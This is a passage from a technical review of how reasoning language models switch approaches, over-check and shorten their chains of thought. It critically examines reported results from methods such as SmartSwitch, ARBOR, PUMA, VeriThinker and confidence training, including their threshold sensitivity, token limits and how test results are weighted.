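One weakness of the penalty is that it discourages every early switch, including those away from bad approaches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, tried to be more selective. Their system works as follows:

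1. It watches for phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Let me try another method".
2. A process reward model, which is a model trained to rate reasoning steps, scores the approach that the model is about to leave.
3. If the score is above 0.7, the system deletes the switch and adds a prompt to explore the idea more deeply. It does this at most three times per problem.

On AIME 2024, the reported score of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the switching penalty. QwQ-32B's score rose from 79.5% to 86.7%.

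However, the gains at a threshold of 0.70 nearly vanish when the threshold changes slightly, and a real effect should not be that sensitive. Zhang and colleagues also tested five models at thresholds of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71. Accuracy was lower than without SmartSwitch in ten of those 15 tests and at most 1.1 points higher in the other five.

The number of runs is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 32 responses per problem. Such averages could take almost any value between 0% and 100%, but the ten main SmartSwitch scores on AIME, for five models and two years of the contest, are all multiples of 1/30, as they would be if each model had answered the 30 problems once. If these are single runs, the gain for QwQ-32B is about two problems.

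### What a gain would prove

If a larger test confirmed the gains from both methods, it would show that the interventions improve accuracy, but not that the models had been abandoning approaches they could have finished.

The switching penalty changes all the text that follows, including which approaches the model tries next. It also leaves fewer abandoned attempts in the trace, which could raise accuracy because text from failed branches can lower it. SmartSwitch adds encouragement and scores from a second model, which may reflect information about the problem that the first model lacks. When Zhang and colleagues intervened without the scores, the small model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 18.9%, slightly below the original 20.0%. When they used scores to decide when to intervene, accuracy ranged from 21.1% to 36.7% across four reward models. Much of any benefit therefore depends on the second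 model's scores, not on persistence alone.

A more direct experiment would cut a trace just before a switch and resample from there, with the model either continuing its approach or starting a new one. If continuing led to more correct answers for the same number of tokens, the switch was premature. Sending the model back to its earlier approach at randomly chosen switches would show how much of the gain comes from the interruption itself.

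### Switching in newer models

The link between difficulty and switching also appears in models from 2026. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, gave three open-weight models 113 research problems, most of them unsolved. Level 0 problems have known solutions, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. The table shows switches per 1,000 tokens, counted from keywords.

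| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |

All three models switched more on harder problems. The paper reports that weaker models switch more at every level, but DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, switched more than GLM at level 0. The ranking by strength is also rough, since the models solved three, two and one problems.

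The simplest interpretation of the paper is that models give up on approaches sooner when problems are hard. In one failed trace, DeepSeek wrote that it was going to fail and submitted a guess. But nobody knows which approaches to an unsolved problem are promising, so switching quickly could be a sensible response to ideas that don't work.

### Checking abandoned approaches by program

In puzzles, a program can determine whether an abandoned line of reasoning could still have led to a solution. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B on logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. A language model converted each step into a standard form, and a program used the converted steps to track the puzzle's state.

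Half of the switches flagged as underthinking by a keyword match were away from an approach that could no longer succeed. Penalizing those keywords would therefore discourage justified switches about as often as premature ones.

Leaving a branch that could still succeed had little connection with wrong answers. Traces in which the model did this had 1.07 times the odds of a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. The figure was 2.90 for traces in which the model derived something the puzzle didn't permit. The main drawback of leaving a good branch was extra text. The model returned to the branch in between a fifth and seven tenths of cases, depending on the task, after writing a median of 20.8% of the trace outside it. When the model had wrongly rejected a branch as impossible, it returned much less often, and the median text written outside the branch was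 37.5% of the trace.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that underthinking causes many wrong answers, but it has weaknesses. Leaving a good branch makes a trace longer, so comparing traces of the same length hides any harm that comes from the extra length. Expert reviewers also confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking, and label errors tend to pull an odds ratio towards 1. The program checks only that a solution exists, not whether Qwen3-8B could have found it.

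Peng and colleagues tested whether the model could finish individual approaches from its own traces. They gave it the problem and one approach, made it almost unable to write words such as "wait" and "but", and let it continue to an answer. Unlike the judges in the original study, the model didn't see the correct answer. Between 11.6% and 13.8% of approaches led to a right answer and were short enough to keep as training data.

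This is a stricter test of a good approach, and far fewer approaches passed it than the 70% figure might suggest, although one percentage counts approaches and the other counts whole responses. The test may still be too lenient, because the model might have solved some of the problems without the approach. Peng and colleagues don't report how often the model succeeded when given only the problem under the same restrictions.

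### How one model can have both faults

QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 approaches to the ellipse problem and wrote 13 solutions to 2 + 3. Both responses could come from a tendency to start another attempt without judging the current one well. The new attempt is overthinking if the model already has a right answer and underthinking if it has only a good start.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) models a solver that picks an approach, tries it and may switch after failing. Switching helps when the failure is evidence that the current approach is worse than the alternatives.

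Suppose, with invented numbers, that one approach works on 60% of attempts and another on 10%. If the model picks each approach half the time, a failed attempt probably used the worse one, and switching raises the next attempt's chance of success from about 25% to 45%. If the model picks the better approach 90% of the time, a failed attempt probably used the better one and failed by chance, and switching lowers the next attempt's chance of success from 50% to 20%. A model that switches equally readily in both cases will make mistakes in one of them.

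*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models' activations carry signals about whether an answer is correct, but that models use these signals poorly for early checks. The survey offers this as one explanation for overthinking. It could also help explain underthinking if models are equally poor at using such signals to judge unfinished approaches.

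Some evidence suggests that training can reduce both faults at once. Peng and colleagues trained models to prefer successful completions of an approach over what they had originally written after switching away from it. Qwen3-8B's average response to grade-school problems fell from 1,759 to 637 tokens, with almost no change in accuracy. On AIME 2024, its responses became 30% shorter and its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 64.6%. Its accuracy also rose, from 23.5% to 26.6%, when it had to continue from a wrong first approach, so the training didn't simply make it stick with whatever it tried first.

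But the preferred texts were usually much shorter than the rejected ones, so the models may have learned to write less in general. The tests also stopped every response at 14,336 tokens. Qwen3-8B's AIME responses originally averaged 10,895 tokens, so many probably reached that limit, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from more responses finishing within it.

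## What happens when apparently wasted steps are removed?

If a step is redundant, the model should answer just as accurately without it. Researchers have tried removing steps in three ways, and unchanged accuracy means something different in each case. Deleting steps from a finished trace tests whether the answer depends on them when the rest of the trace is already written. Stopping a model early tests whether it can answer from what it has written so far. Training a model to write less changes the model and may change how it reaches its answers, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the original model could have skipped the missing steps.

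### Pruning a finished trace

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* prunes traces by scoring each step's probability of necessity and sufficiency. A step scores high if the model reaches the right answer with it but not without it. To estimate the score, the researchers replace a step in a successful trace with one that conflicts with it, resample the rest of the trace and grade the answers. Roughly, a step scores 0.8 if eight of ten rollouts end in a wrong answer, and 0.1 if only one does. Steps with low scores are candidates for pruning.

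On ten questions, pruning raised the average step score from 0.41 to 0.88. Some rise is inevitable, because dropping the lowest scores raises any average. For example, three steps scoring 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 average 0.4, and removing the first two leaves 0.9. The low starting average suggests that the traces contained many dispensable steps, but the score doesn't measure accuracy. A direct test would compare how often the model answers correctly from the pruned and the full traces.

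The scores can also mislead about which steps are safe to cut. Replacing a step with a conflicting one can disrupt the model's reasoning even if the model never needed the original, so the original looks necessary. When a trace states a key result twice, each copy may score low because the model can use the other, but deleting both removes the result.

### Stopping early

A program can't cut everything after the commitment point, because that point is known only in hindsight. One rule that Min and colleagues tested stops the model when consecutive trial answers agree. It reduced Qwen3-30B's token use by 90.9%, but average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%.

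Their own method, PUMA, is more cautious:

1. A small model compares each step with the one before and flags it if the two are similar in meaning.
2. At a flagged step, PUMA asks for a trial answer, which must have a confidence above 0.98. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. The model continues to the next flagged step and gives another trial answer. PUMA stops it if the answer is the same and confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03.
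4. As a fallback after 50 steps, PUMA can stop a run of repetitive steps if the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

Across five models and five tests, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens with little change in average accuracy. Its repetition check helped preserve accuracy. When Min and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 for trial answers at every step instead of only at steps flagged as repetitive, the saving rose from 35.6% to 46.0%, but accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points.

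The fallback accounted for more than a third of that model's saving. In the three models analysed, 53% to 68% of the answers the fallback cut short were wrong and would also have been wrong after the full trace. Much of the saving therefore comes from ending failed attempts early, not from cutting text after a right answer.

### Suppressing checks

Long and colleagues let the model finish but discourage it from checking results that are probably right. They first collected 10,000 of the model's past checks, and GPT-5 labelled each one necessary if it corrected something and unnecessary otherwise. When the model starts a new check, a program finds the 30 past checks with the most similar surrounding text. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. The program does not intervene when the model changes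 strategy.

Across three models and five sets of mathematics problems, the method saved between 5% and 17% of tokens, and about 8–9% on average. The 20.3% saving reported in the paper's abstract comes from suppressing every check the program detects. Accuracy rose in six of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. On AIME 2025, it fell by 2.9 points for two models and rose by 2.3 for the third.

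Suppressing every detected check had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, by up to 4.4 points. This is good evidence that the checks help somewhat as a group, even though most of them change nothing. The selective method seems to avoid part of the loss, though many of its differences are small enough to be chance.

### Training models to write less

Three training methods shorten traces without giving the model short traces to copy:

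| What the training targets | Study | Models | Tokens saved | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the first stable answer | Chang and colleagues | Two distilled R1 models | 53%, 57% | +7.3, +6.4 |
| Judging whether solutions are right | Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *VeriThinker* | Three distilled R1 models | 24–34% | +0.4 to +3.1 |
| Predicting its own confidence | Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* | Four models from different families | 10–19% | −0.7 to +1.1 |

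Chang and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as the model writes more after first stating its final answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta L & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the number of reasoning tokens after that first statement. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, $\beta$ is 0.0002, so 1,400 such tokens reduce the reward from 1 to 0.72.

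Much of the large gain in accuracy is due to the limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On AIME 2024, 73% of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces hit the limit before the reasoning ended, and training raised accuracy from 19.2% to 29.0%. On MATH-500, where only 7% hit the limit, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7%. The SmartSwitch study reported 28.9% on AIME 2024 for the same model without this training. The training may therefore have helped the model finish within the limit without making it better at mathematics.

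It also cut text that the penalty didn't target. Removing everything after the first statement of the answer would have saved only about 40% of the original model's tokens, but the trained model saved 53% and still wrote 14% of its reasoning after that point. The text before the answer must have become shorter too, perhaps because the training algorithm separately penalises very long responses.

VeriThinker trains the model to judge whether a worked solution is correct, using about 340,000 pairs of a question and a solution. It never trains the model to solve problems. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that can tell correct work from incorrect work has less need to recheck.

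VeriThinker tested this by cutting solutions to 50 problems just before the first "Wait" and measuring the probability that "Wait" came next. Training on verification lowered that probability, as did ordinary training on shortened traces. With planted errors such as 3 × 7 = 27, the verification-trained model was slightly more likely than the original to write "Wait", while the model trained on shortened traces was still less likely. This suggests that training on verification removes unneeded checks more than needed ones, although "Wait" is only a rough sign of checking.

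Hosseini and colleagues pause the model's traces before occurrences of "Wait" and ask for a trial answer. They calculate the answer's confidence as PUMA does, then train the model to state it as a percentage. The model writes normally afterwards, and its traces are shorter even though the training doesn't reward short traces. When the percentages were shuffled among the examples, the traces no longer got shorter, so the effect depends on matching each percentage to its point in the trace. This fits the steering experiments in which raising a model's confidence made it backtrack less.

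### What the shortened models leave out

Li and colleagues used the ThinkARM labels to compare the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 with three models trained to produce shorter reasoning. L1 and ThinkPrune were trained with length limits, while A&Z, named after its developers Arora and Zanette, was trained by comparing the lengths of responses to the same problem. The table gives the percentage of tokens under each of the main labels.

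| Model | Read | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 9,897 |
| L1 | 9.3 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 2,437 |
| ThinkPrune | 6.5 | 20.8 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 4,054 |
| A&Z | 5.1 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 5,312 |

L1 and ThinkPrune lost much of their analysis and verification. L1 wrote 83% fewer tokens of analysis and 85% fewer of verification than the original. A&Z stayed closer to the original mix, although its share of exploration fell by a third.

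Hosseini and colleagues summarise such changes as half the sum of the absolute differences in the shares. By that measure, the mix shifted by about 14 percentage points for L1, 12 for ThinkPrune and 6 for A&Z. Length explains part of this ranking, because restating the problem and giving the answer take some text in any trace. Their shares therefore rise as the rest shrinks, and A&Z's traces were shortened the least. According to Chang and colleagues, L1's developers also started from a version of the distilled R1 that had already been trained for 1,750 extra steps, so the length limit may not explain all of L1's changes.

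The confidence-trained models also kept nearly the same mix of steps. Their traces became only 10–19% shorter, and checking takes up about a tenth of a typical trace, so almost all of the cut could have come from checking. But the mix changed little, which suggests that confidence training didn't simply turn checking off.

Keeping the mix doesn't guarantee accuracy. Chang and colleagues tested what appear to be the same three shortened models on MATH-500, where the original model scored 85.1%. L1 scored 84.8%, ThinkPrune 83.1% and A&Z 81.8%, so A&Z lost the most accuracy even though its mix was closest to the original's.

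### Where accuracy falls

Blunt methods of shortening reasoning reduce accuracy most on hard problems. When Min and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B a word limit in the prompt, its accuracy fell by 5 points on MATH-500, 47 on AIME 2024 and 63 on AIME 2025. The pattern was milder in the three models that Chen and colleagues trained on shortened traces. Each lost more accuracy on AIME 2024 (5 to 13 points) than on MATH-500 (2 to 9 points).

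More selective methods cause smaller losses, which may not show up in an average. The table shows how PUMA changed accuracy, in percentage points, for three of its five models.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.4 | +10.0 | +3.3 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +2.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | −1.0 | +3.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
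| Qwen3-30B | −0.2 | +6.7 | −3.3 | +3.1 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

Average accuracy rose for all three models even though accuracy fell on both MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The average counts each test equally, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024 have as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. The AIME 2024 gains amount to three, one and two problems, while OlympiadBench has several hundred problems, so all three models probably gave fewer right answers in total. Min and colleagues weight the token savings by the size of each test, so their headline figures for savings and accuracy are based on different weightings of the tests.

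Confidence training has a similar problem. Hosseini and colleagues report no statistically significant change in any model's average accuracy. But accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for gpt-oss-20b, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by 1.8 for a small Gemma model. All three falls exceed their margins of error, though across 20 combinations of model and test, chance alone would produce about one rise or fall that did so.

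Even a single test can hide a loss in accuracy if most of its problems are easy. Suppose a test has 450 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and a model with shortened reasoning does just as well on the easy ones but ten percentage points worse on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy falls by only one point.
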